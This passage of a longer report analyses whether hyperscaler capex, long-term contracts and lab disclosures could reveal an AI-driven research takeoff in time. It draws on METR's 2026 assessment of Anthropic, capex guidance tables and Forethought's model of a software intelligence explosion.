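In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, grouped the measures into inputs, process and outputs. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

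All these figures measure activity, which can grow without speeding up progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure progress instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, headcount and computing power. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

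METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers gave 1.4.

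METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. If that is right, training hardware grew at much the same rate as before while progress doubled, and someone counting chips or dollars would have seen little sign of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders also had trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone are consistent with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. The recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

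### How a tenfold gain in labor can leave spending unchanged

The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers to double the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the relation

capability = compute multiplier × training compute

where the compute multiplier is the gain from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multiplier has to grow more than twice as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

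Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments is unchanged, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup, so working two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labor. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which is close, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

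On this estimate, AI multiplied a laboratory's effective research labor by about ten, without a matching rise in its payroll or training hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that extra labor roughly doubled the pace of progress before a shortage of computing power began to limit it. He thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later, and that some of the speedup came from research becoming easier, for example through gains from reinforcement learning.

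The agents do need chips. Udinmwen reports that top researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would run up a bill of $8.4 billion a year. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so the hardware behind that bill could cost at most about six times as much, or $50 billion. A hyperscaler that bought all of it within a year would add $12.6 billion to its capex each quarter, compared with the four hyperscalers' combined capex of $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

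### Four rounds of guidance

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the hyperscalers' January, July and October forecasts for 2026. The April figures come from *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026), which covers three of the companies. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
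| Amazon | 200 | – | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | – | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's fiscal year starts in July, so its $190 billion may cover a different period from the other figures in its row. The fall to $175 billion therefore may not be a cut.

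From January to October the midpoints rose by $85 billion, or 13%. Microsoft accounted for $30 billion of the increase, Amazon and Alphabet for $20 billion each, and Meta for $15 billion. The entire increase had occurred by July. It had several causes, which have very different implications for anyone looking for a takeoff.

In April, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors of "unprecedented internal and external demand" for AI computing. Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts had nearly doubled in one quarter, to $462 billion. The internal demand presumably includes Google's own AI research, but Alphabet's capex figure doesn't separate spending on that research from spending on search or advertising. Amazon also cites customer demand to justify its spending, and expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

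Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion, or 13%, to more expensive components, and Meta also cited higher prices. If higher prices made up the same share of all four companies' October guidance, they would account for about $96 billion, more than the whole increase since January. That is an upper bound on their part in the revision, because memory was already getting more expensive in January and the first forecasts must have allowed for some of that. Still, the companies could have raised their guidance this much without planning to buy any more servers.

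Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity it had arranged to use, which delayed the spending. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's quarterly capex of $45.2 billion was below analysts' forecasts for the same reason. The lower spending forecast alone did not show that the cause was late deliveries rather than weaker demand. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had grown 48%, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply.

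### The two series on one calendar

| 2026 | AI research | Hyperscalers' spending |
|---|---|---|
| January | | Guidance of at least $640 billion |
| February | Claude leads under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D | |
| April | | Alphabet and Meta raise guidance by $5 billion and $10 billion |
| July | Anthropic samples 15,000 research tasks | Guidance of $720–745 billion |
| August | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D | |
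| September | OpenAI announces its research intern; Anthropic publishes the 26% figure | |
| October | METR finishes its work inside Anthropic | Third-quarter capex of over $210 billion; guidance of $720–740 billion |
| November | METR reports that progress has about doubled | |

A reader who saw only the right-hand column would have concluded that the AI boom was continuing, with higher prices and too little supply. That conclusion is correct, but it would have been just as reasonable if Claude had still led 1% of Anthropic's research. The midpoint of the combined guidance fell slightly between July and October, as the laboratories published their most striking figures.

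Spending increased between January and July as Claude's share of the research rose, but a direct link is doubtful because a large chip order usually takes about half a year to arrive. Much of the hardware that the companies paid for between April and September must therefore have been on order by March, when Claude still led very little of the work. METR's data put the start of the acceleration in October 2025, so a few well-informed managers could have been reacting to early signs of it, but the accounts would not distinguish their orders from the rest.

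Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, so their providers' accounts mix any new hardware for their research with hardware for everyone else.

### How many quarters a faster trend needs

The third quarter of 2026 set a record. Whether this meant the spending trend had changed depends on how much quarterly growth normally varies.

From the second quarter of 2023, when the capex boom began, to the end of 2024, the four companies' combined capex grew by 8.7%, 16.6%, 5.8%, 22.5%, 11.3% and 22.5% in successive quarters. The average is 14.6%, close to the 14.2% a quarter that Epoch AI's trend of 70% a year implies. Quarterly growth typically differed from the average by 7.1 percentage points (one standard deviation).

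Suppose that growth speeds up and an observer averages it over *n* new quarters. The uncertainty in comparing the new average with the old one is

standard error = 7.1 × √(1/*n* + 1/6)

where the 6 is the number of quarters behind the old average. A common rule is to call a difference real when it is at least two standard errors. The next table shows how soon the expected difference passes that line.

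| New growth rate per year | Growth per quarter | Quarters until it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.9% | Never |
| 120% | 21.8% | 11 |
| 150% | 25.7% | 3 |
| 200% | 31.6% | 1 |

A rise in growth from 70% to 100% a year would never stand out, because six quarters are too few to establish the old trend. More history would help only if growth had been steady enough for the older quarters to be comparable. The calculation also treats each quarter as independent of the last, which makes detection look easier than it is, since a late delivery lowers one quarter and raises the next. Even after the number of quarters shown in the table, detection is only somewhat more likely than not.

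Confirmation is the longest step. At 150% a year, its three quarters take nine months, and publishing the last quarter's results takes about another month. Adding the two-month decision delay and three-month booking delay from the invented example brings the detection delay to 15 months, compared with 10.5 months in that example.

Based on Fitzgerald's totals and growth rates, combined capex was about $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $172 billion in the second and $210 billion in the third. It therefore grew by about 29% and then 22%. The average of those two rates is about 11 points above the old trend, just short of two standard errors, so a slightly less cautious observer would have wrongly announced a break in the trend.

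In the two quarters before that, however, capex had grown by only 8% a quarter, from about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Over the full year to the third quarter of 2026 it grew by 84%, or 16.5% a quarter, which is well within the normal range. The break appears only if one picks the two strongest quarters after seeing the data.

In the record quarter, Amazon's capex rose by about $24 billion from the previous quarter, over 60% of the four companies' combined increase. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for only about $8 billion of Amazon's increase. The rest came from other parts of Amazon, such as its retail business, or from finance leases that the AWS figure may leave out.

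The companies' October guidance implies spending of $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, between 2% less and 7% more than in the third. The actual figure could be higher, because Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald also counts its finance leases. But if the guidance is about right, the apparent break will have disappeared when the companies report early in 2027.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a different method to look for a break in the trend of AI capabilities. It fits several curves to past data, some straight and some bending upward, and checks which best predicts later data that was held back. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. The study was published on April 16, more than six months before METR's report, so public benchmark scores hinted at acceleration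 earlier than capex did. But Claude led little of Anthropic's research at the time, so the acceleration may have had a cause other than AI taking over research.

### What Stanford's tracker is built to notice

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker*, which Stanford economists update every month, applies a more formal test to the whole US economy using 12 indicators of takeoff. The "mild" grade, one below "strong", starts at the 80th percentile of an indicator's simulated range. Figures at or below the 20th percentile count as evidence against a takeoff, and those between the 20th and 80th are neutral.

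In mid-2026, the researchers found no decisive evidence of takeoff. Seven indicators were neutral, including growth in output and productivity. The evidence was mild for electricity generation, the share of information-processing equipment, and software's share of the combined stock of software and R&D. It was strong for two indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in business assets.

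The two "strong" grades are less impressive than they sound because the researchers fit a trend to each indicator, then center the simulated range on the trend's 2010 level and hold it flat instead of extending the trend. An indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will therefore move further above the range until it earns a "strong" grade. The researchers chose this deliberately because they regard a persistent trend toward capital as evidence in itself. The test of quarterly capex above instead checks whether growth has departed from its trend, so capex growing steadily at 70% a year would quickly pass the Stanford test but never pass the capex test.

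Stanford's researchers also designed the tracker to measure effects on the economy rather than to give early warning, and they deliberately leave out what they call "more leading, speculative indicators". They reject the ratio of capital to output, a measure close to capex, because it could move either way. Companies may accumulate equipment before automation raises output, which would push the ratio up, but in a real takeoff each unit of capital would produce more, which would push it down. Capex is ambiguous in the same way, since heavy spending might come before a takeoff or might mean that the spending has yet to pay off.

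### What companies reveal by signing long contracts

The best argument for using spending data as an early signal is based on what companies have promised to spend rather than on current capex. Executives know more than outsiders about AI's progress, and a binding contract is costly if they are wrong.

By October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count includes data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's disclosure of $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that have not yet begun and other obligations. The purchase commitments are 4.6 times the midpoint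 of Alphabet's 2026 capex guidance.

The laboratories have made similar commitments. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $71 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company has to keep paying. Its managers would be unlikely to accept such terms unless they expected demand to grow a great deal.

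The executives also said spending would rise again in 2027. Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly", and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

Capex of $1 trillion would be a marked slowdown, even though that forecast sounds the most like a takeoff. It is only 37% above the midpoint of the 2026 guidance, and capex has been growing by about 70% a year. One reason for a slowdown may be that the companies have less spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is what remains from operations after capex, was $62 billion over the year to September, down 70% from a year earlier. It was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. If investor reactions like this limit spending,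 capex could level off just as AI research speeds up.

Another weakness of commitments as evidence is that they reflect what managers believed when they signed. A total at the end of September combines contracts signed days earlier with others that may be years old, and most of Alphabet's were probably negotiated before Claude led 25% of any kind of work. The change in commitments from one quarter to the next is more informative than the total, but it still reflects decisions that began months earlier. A lease that runs to 2045 is also consistent with very different beliefs about when a takeoff might come, including the belief that it won't.

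The executives' beliefs may not concern AI research. An executive who expects customers to buy far more AI services has good reason to sign the same contracts as one who expects AI to automate its own development. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence on each earnings call, and found no mentions on Amazon's and Alphabet's October calls.

Forlini and Parekh drew different totals for Anthropic's commitments from the share filing it published on October 26. Forlini (2026) reported up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while Parekh (2026) reported about $800 billion in *AI*. They probably counted different categories. Adding up several companies' commitments can also count the same spending twice, since a hyperscaler may order chips to fulfill its contract with Anthropic.

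### What Anthropic and OpenAI have to publish

A laboratory's own accounts might show more of what is happening inside it than the hyperscalers' accounts do, but until 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to publish any. Anthropic has now filed a Form S-1 to list on Nasdaq, as SpaceX did before it. Once listed, Anthropic will have to file the same periodic reports as the hyperscalers. OpenAI submitted only a confidential draft of its S-1, which the public can't read, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. The company had not decided when to go public, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*, but Parekh expects it to list in 2027.

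Unless Anthropic carries out its plan to set up its own data centers, its future accounts will not count most of its spending on chips as capex, because rent for computing power is an operating expense. Total research costs would not show how much of the research AI does, and no US accounting rule requires a company to report that.

The risk statements in a share filing may be more useful than the numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as presenting "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of the business plan. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic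 has already crossed it.

Companies have a legal reason to disclose risks candidly in their filings, because investors can sue over risks that were left out. But companies update these disclosures on their filing schedule, and lawyers tend to include every conceivable risk, so an alarming sentence is easy to overlook among many pages of warnings.

Everything else that outsiders learned in 2026 came from voluntary disclosure. Anthropic published the 26% figure and gave METR access, but kept the right to redact METR's findings. It also plans to place independent evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessors'. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why a second opinion helps. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible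 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to disclose how far AI has automated their R&D, how fast their AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic are among the paper's authors, according to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, so the proposal has some support inside the companies it would bind. Only one of the four items, the division of research spending, concerns spending, and capex does not reveal it.

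Better information would also lag. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR's report persuaded several forecasters to expect fully automated research sooner. But the report came about 13 months after the acceleration it measured had begun, by which time a year-long takeoff would have been over. Ten of those months passed before METR started work at Anthropic. The work took 11 weeks, and METR published its report a week after leaving.

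## Forethought's model of a takeoff without new hardware

A software intelligence explosion, which needs no new hardware, could be over in much less than a year. Davidson and Houlden (2025), of the research organization Forethought, estimated its possible speed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

In Davidson and Houlden's model, the takeoff begins on the day a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the company's computing power stays fixed and only its software improves. Software here includes algorithms, training data and ways of getting more out of a finished AI model. Davidson and Houlden also assume that people never delay the work, for instance to check that a new AI model is safe. Such checks would make the takeoff longer.

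### What sets the pace

The model's first number is the **initial speed-up**, or how much faster software improves once AI does all the research. A simple calculation gives 15-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same chips for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast adds no duplication, so it raises the pace 5.5-fold. AI researchers gave survey answers between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

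The **returns to software research**, *r*, determine whether progress then accelerates. *r* is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, each software doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer.

The best data come from an Epoch AI study of computer vision, which put *r* at about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden first raise this to about 4, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI and because developers keep improving models after training. They then lower it to 1.2, because computing power would no longer grow, researchers would lose the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware, and returns would probably have worsened by the time AI takes over the research. Leaving out either upward adjustment would bring the median below 1, so the evidence for acceleration is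 weak. The final range, 0.4 to 3.6, implies about a 60% chance that progress speeds up at first.

The last main number is the **distance to the limits of software**. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They think software could close that gap and then improve by another four to ten factors of ten. Effective compute, which combines computing power with gains from better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as one year of AI progress. After also allowing for uncertainty about the first gap, they estimate that the limit is 6 to 16 years of progress away.

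They call this a massive uncertainty. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), their colleague James Tillman objects to part of the reasoning, which applies a rule for sizing language models to the brain. By that rule, an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

### One run with numbers

The model adapts a standard equation from growth economics. *S* is the level of software, *L* is AI labor, *C* is computing power for experiments and *R* is research effort:

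speed of software improvement = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

The last line creates the feedback loop, because better software provides more AI labor. α is the weight of labor relative to experiments. λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way, and β is above 0 because good ideas get harder to find. The constants a, b, c and d only set the starting speed. Together, the three lines show how long each doubling of software takes compared with the one before:

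next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p = λα and r = λα/β. The median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give p = 0.3 and r = 1.2. After each doubling *r* falls by a fixed amount, and it reaches zero at the limit of software.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, counting an improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as having twice as many AI workers. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The second takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 2^−0.05 ≈ 96.6% as long, or 11.0 days.

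To convert doublings into years of progress, Davidson and Houlden assume that software and growing computing power each contributed half of recent AI progress. If only software improves, a year's worth of overall progress therefore takes eight doublings instead of four. The median limit of 11 years of progress is 88 doublings away, so *r* falls by about 0.014 with each doubling.

In this run the doublings get shorter until the fifth month, when they take 8.6 days. By then *r* has dropped below 1 and progress begins to slow. The run reaches three years of progress after 7.3 months and 4.4 years after 12 months. A steady eightfold pace would have produced 4.0 years in the same time, so at the median the feedback loop adds only 0.4 years and most of the progress comes from the initial speed-up.

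Changing only the returns gives very different takeoffs:

| Returns (*r*) | Progress after 4 months | Progress after 12 months | Time to 3 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 12 years |
| 1.2 | 1.6 years | 4.4 years | 7.3 months |
| 2.4 | 9.4 years | 10.3 years | 3.2 months |

The initial speed-up matters about as much, because it scales the whole timetable. The median run would need 29 months to make three years of progress at the low end of the speed-up's range, and less than two months at the high end. The distance to the limit matters less for a takeoff of this size. Reducing it from 11 years to 6 increases the time needed only from 7.3 months to 9.3.

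The fastest row is the least plausible because software doubles about every five hours at its peak, and a company has to train a new model, or at least modify the old one, before it can benefit from a better design. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. It argues that models built on smooth equations leave this out, and that very rapid acceleration would probably end once the generation time could shrink no further.

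Davidson and Houlden tried a version of the model in which some software gains go into making training faster, and their results barely changed. But that version sets no minimum on how long training takes. If a training run needed at least a week, progress could still be very fast but would have to come in a few big jumps.

### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing each parameter's value at random from its range. The table gives the share of runs in which a given amount of progress happened within a year or within four months.

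| Progress, at recent rates | Within 1 year | Within 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to its reasoning model o3. In the simulated takeoffs, a similar advance would start from AI that already does the work of a leading company's researchers.

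About two-thirds of the model's runs that fit three years of progress into one year also fit it into four months. If the model is roughly right, a takeoff fast enough to worry about is more likely to last one or two earnings seasons than four. The four months may not begin when the takeoff does, because an accelerating run is fastest somewhat later.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust at most one significant figure. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30%, probably because that version also uses more favorable values for the returns and the limits. This version ties AI's growing contribution to computing power, which grows about 4,000-fold over the five years and then stops. Heavy spending would therefore come before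 AI's boost to research reached full strength, and would not show when the fastest progress was about to begin.

### Earnings reports in a four-month and a twelve-month takeoff

The next table lists the earnings reports that would appear during takeoffs with different start dates, assuming the hyperscalers publish results 28 days after each calendar quarter ends. The last column counts only reports that cover spending made at least five months after the takeoff starts. The five months combine the invented delays from earlier, two months to decide on more spending and three to make the first large payments.

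| Takeoff | Results published before it ends (months covered) | Reports that could include a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 1 – Apr 30 | Jan 28 (Oct–Dec), Apr 28 (Jan–Mar) | 0 |
| Feb 1 – May 31 | Apr 28 (Jan–Mar) | 0 |
| Mar 1 – Jun 30 | Apr 28 (Jan–Mar) | 0 |
| Jan 1 – Dec 31 | Jan 28 (Oct–Dec), Apr 28 (Jan–Mar), Jul 28 (Apr–Jun), Oct 28 (Jul–Sep) | 2 |
| Feb 1 – Jan 31 | Apr 28 (Jan–Mar), Jul 28 (Apr–Jun), Oct 28 (Jul–Sep), Jan 28 (Oct–Dec) | 2 |
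| Mar 1 – Feb 28 | Apr 28 (Jan–Mar), Jul 28 (Apr–Jun), Oct 28 (Jul–Sep), Jan 28 (Oct–Dec) | 2 |

A four-month takeoff ends before the first payment it causes is made, whatever its start date. If companies reported every six months on the same 28-day schedule, they would publish no reports during a takeoff that ran from February to May.

In the twelve-month cases, the first report that could include a reaction comes out with 95 to 156 days left in the twelve months. The second, which observers would want as confirmation, comes out with 64, 3 or 31 days left, depending on the start date. Neither leaves enough time for a response that takes six months. In the median run with a January 1 onset, AI would make 4.4 years of progress in the twelve months, and 3.9 of them would have happened by October 28, when the second report comes out.

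Guidance could come sooner. If managers approve a new budget two months after the onset, the first guidance that could include it comes out on April 28 for takeoffs starting in January or February, and on July 28 for one starting in March. In a twelve-month takeoff, that leaves seven to nine months, enough for a government to complete a six-month response, but only if it acts on a single forecast. In a four-month takeoff, the guidance would come out two days before the end for a January start, 33 days before the end for a February start, and four weeks after the end for a March start.

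### Would better software sell more chips?

These dates are based on the assumption that managers respond to a takeoff by ordering hardware. Managers have no reason to do so in the model, because it holds computing power constant. Davidson and Houlden describe this as a conservative simplification and expect computing power to keep growing in reality.

Chips ordered before the takeoff began would keep arriving. If hardware kept growing at its recent rate, it would directly add about half a year of AI progress per year, bringing the model's median run to about 4.9 years of progress in 12 months. Hardware would account for about a tenth of that total, and spending on it would follow earlier plans.

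New orders would be better evidence of a takeoff. Epoch AI argued that better software raises spending on computing. Many commentators expected it to reduce orders in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model with about a tenth of the computing power that comparable models had used. Epoch AI's first reason was that better algorithms improve the results a laboratory can expect from a very large training run, which gives it more reason to pay for one. The second was that they make AI services cheaper and better, so customers who can use AI in place of other inputs, such as human labor, may buy so much more that total spending rises.

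The second reason holds only if AI is a good enough substitute for other goods. When AI gets cheaper, its share of total spending rises if the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods is above 1, and falls if it is below 1.

Recent history fits Epoch AI's view. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining has fallen about threefold a year, while spending on AI computing has risen more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era. Better algorithms therefore don't prevent a spending boom, but companies had other reasons to spend more, so these trends don't show how much of the boom the algorithms caused.

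Epoch AI also gives a counterexample in which spending on computers grew to about 1% of US output by 2000 as computers became cheaper, then fell as a share of output even though computers kept improving, perhaps because most people who wanted one had one. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this decline if it can do most human work. Businesses might then spend as much on computing as they now spend on wages, which would raise computing's share of US output about 100-fold, from 0.6% to 60%.

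Even if Epoch AI is right, capex may rise too late to reveal a takeoff while it is happening. Customers can't buy more of a model that its developer keeps to itself, so only the first of Epoch AI's two reasons would apply in a hidden takeoff. No one could build 100 times as much hardware in four months, or even in twelve. A large rise in capex would therefore be likely after a short takeoff, and possible late in a twelve-month one.

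In Forethought's model, doubling the computing power for experiments multiplies the pace of research by 2^(λ(1−α)), which is 2^0.3 at the median, or 1.23. During the takeoff, a company in a close race might pay a great deal for research that goes 23% faster, but it would have to rent the chips or already have them on order. Chip rental prices would therefore be a better indicator of demand for chips than capex.

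### The objection from scarce computing power

If AI researchers multiply while the number of chips stays the same, more and more of them may end up waiting for experiments to finish. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection with a formula that economists use for factories, in which *K* is computing power and *L* is labor, both equal to 1 today:

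pace of research = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily labor can replace computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that ρ is 0, which leaves no fixed ceiling on the pace. If ρ is negative and *K* stays at 1, the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they become. The last column below gives the shortest possible time for three years of overall progress under that ceiling. It ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so actual times would be longer.

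| ρ | Maximum pace of software progress | Shortest time for 3 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 36 months |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 18 months |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 13 months |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 2 months |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 2 days |

An estimate for US manufacturing puts ρ at about −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, a company could not make three years of progress in one year without more computing power.

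Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, gives several reasons to think AI research is different. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which labor per unit of capital varies only about twofold, while a takeoff would multiply labor many times over. Their data also cover workforces that get larger, not workers who get smarter or think faster. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, because abundant AI labor could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop failures early. His best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

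The last of these reasons is mostly a judgment about what researchers could do. The argument about experiments that need less compute is stronger, but it holds only if small experiments predict what happens in large models. Davidson notes that over ten years training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so laboratories could run fewer experiments close to full size, yet algorithms kept improving. The podcast with Tillman raises the objection that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help only at large scale, so automated researchers with small experiments might overlook the next one.

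Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). They used data on how the mix of the two changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek as computing became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so labor could easily replace chips. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

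The data can't settle the dispute, because there are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and none directly measures research computing. The estimates instead assume that research computing was always a third of the computing power used for training. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which is a particular problem for the second estimate.

Whitfill and Wu conclude that an explosion is implausible if σ is below 1, and Davidson's best guess is between 0.83 and 1. But they define an explosion as growth that keeps accelerating without limit, which narrows the disagreement, since growth could still accelerate up to a ceiling. The height of that ceiling matters more for timing than whether one exists. A ceiling of 32 times today's pace would still allow a takeoff to finish between two earnings reports.

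Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, doubts that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. In September, he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. If that threshold is the same as *r* = 1, his *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, below the whole range that Davidson and Houlden considered. In a sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel bring dramatic gains. In the model, that would mean a lower λ.

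Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, lists Naam's main arguments: that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability brought a smaller speed-up, that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money, and that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled has weakened the last argument, but the one about cost has held up better. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found AI progress had accelerated but each further step cost more.

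Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, draws the opposite conclusion from AI's sudden success in mathematics. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, consists largely of well-defined problems whose answers AI can check, and he expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. But checking a proof takes far less computing power than training a model to test an idea, so the analogy is weakest where chips are the constraint.

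### Slower takeoffs are easier to see

On Naam's view, there may be no takeoff measured in months. Progress would depend on ever more spending, so capex would track progress fairly well and continue its trend without a clear break. If the software feedback loop stalls, hardware could still drive a later takeoff. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could also speed up chip design and production, through feedback loops that would start more gradually.

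A low ceiling also gives managers more reason to buy. When AI labor is so abundant that only chips limit research, doubling the chips for experiments doubles the pace of research. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, it raises the pace by 23%. The conditions that lengthen a takeoff to a year or more are therefore also those in which a laboratory most wants new hardware and its orders have time to appear in the accounts.

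Before ordering new hardware, a laboratory could move chips to research from training as well as from serving customers. Whitfill and Wu cite a report that OpenAI spent three times as much on computing power for training as for research in 2024. Moving all of the training share to research would quadruple the computing power available for experiments. If ρ is −0.4, that would raise the ceiling on the pace of progress from about 6 times today's pace to about 23 times, and cut the shortest time for three years of progress from 13 months to just over three. A laboratory could not move all of it, because it would still have to train its new models, but even a partial move would shorten the takeoff.

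## AI 2027 and its successor model

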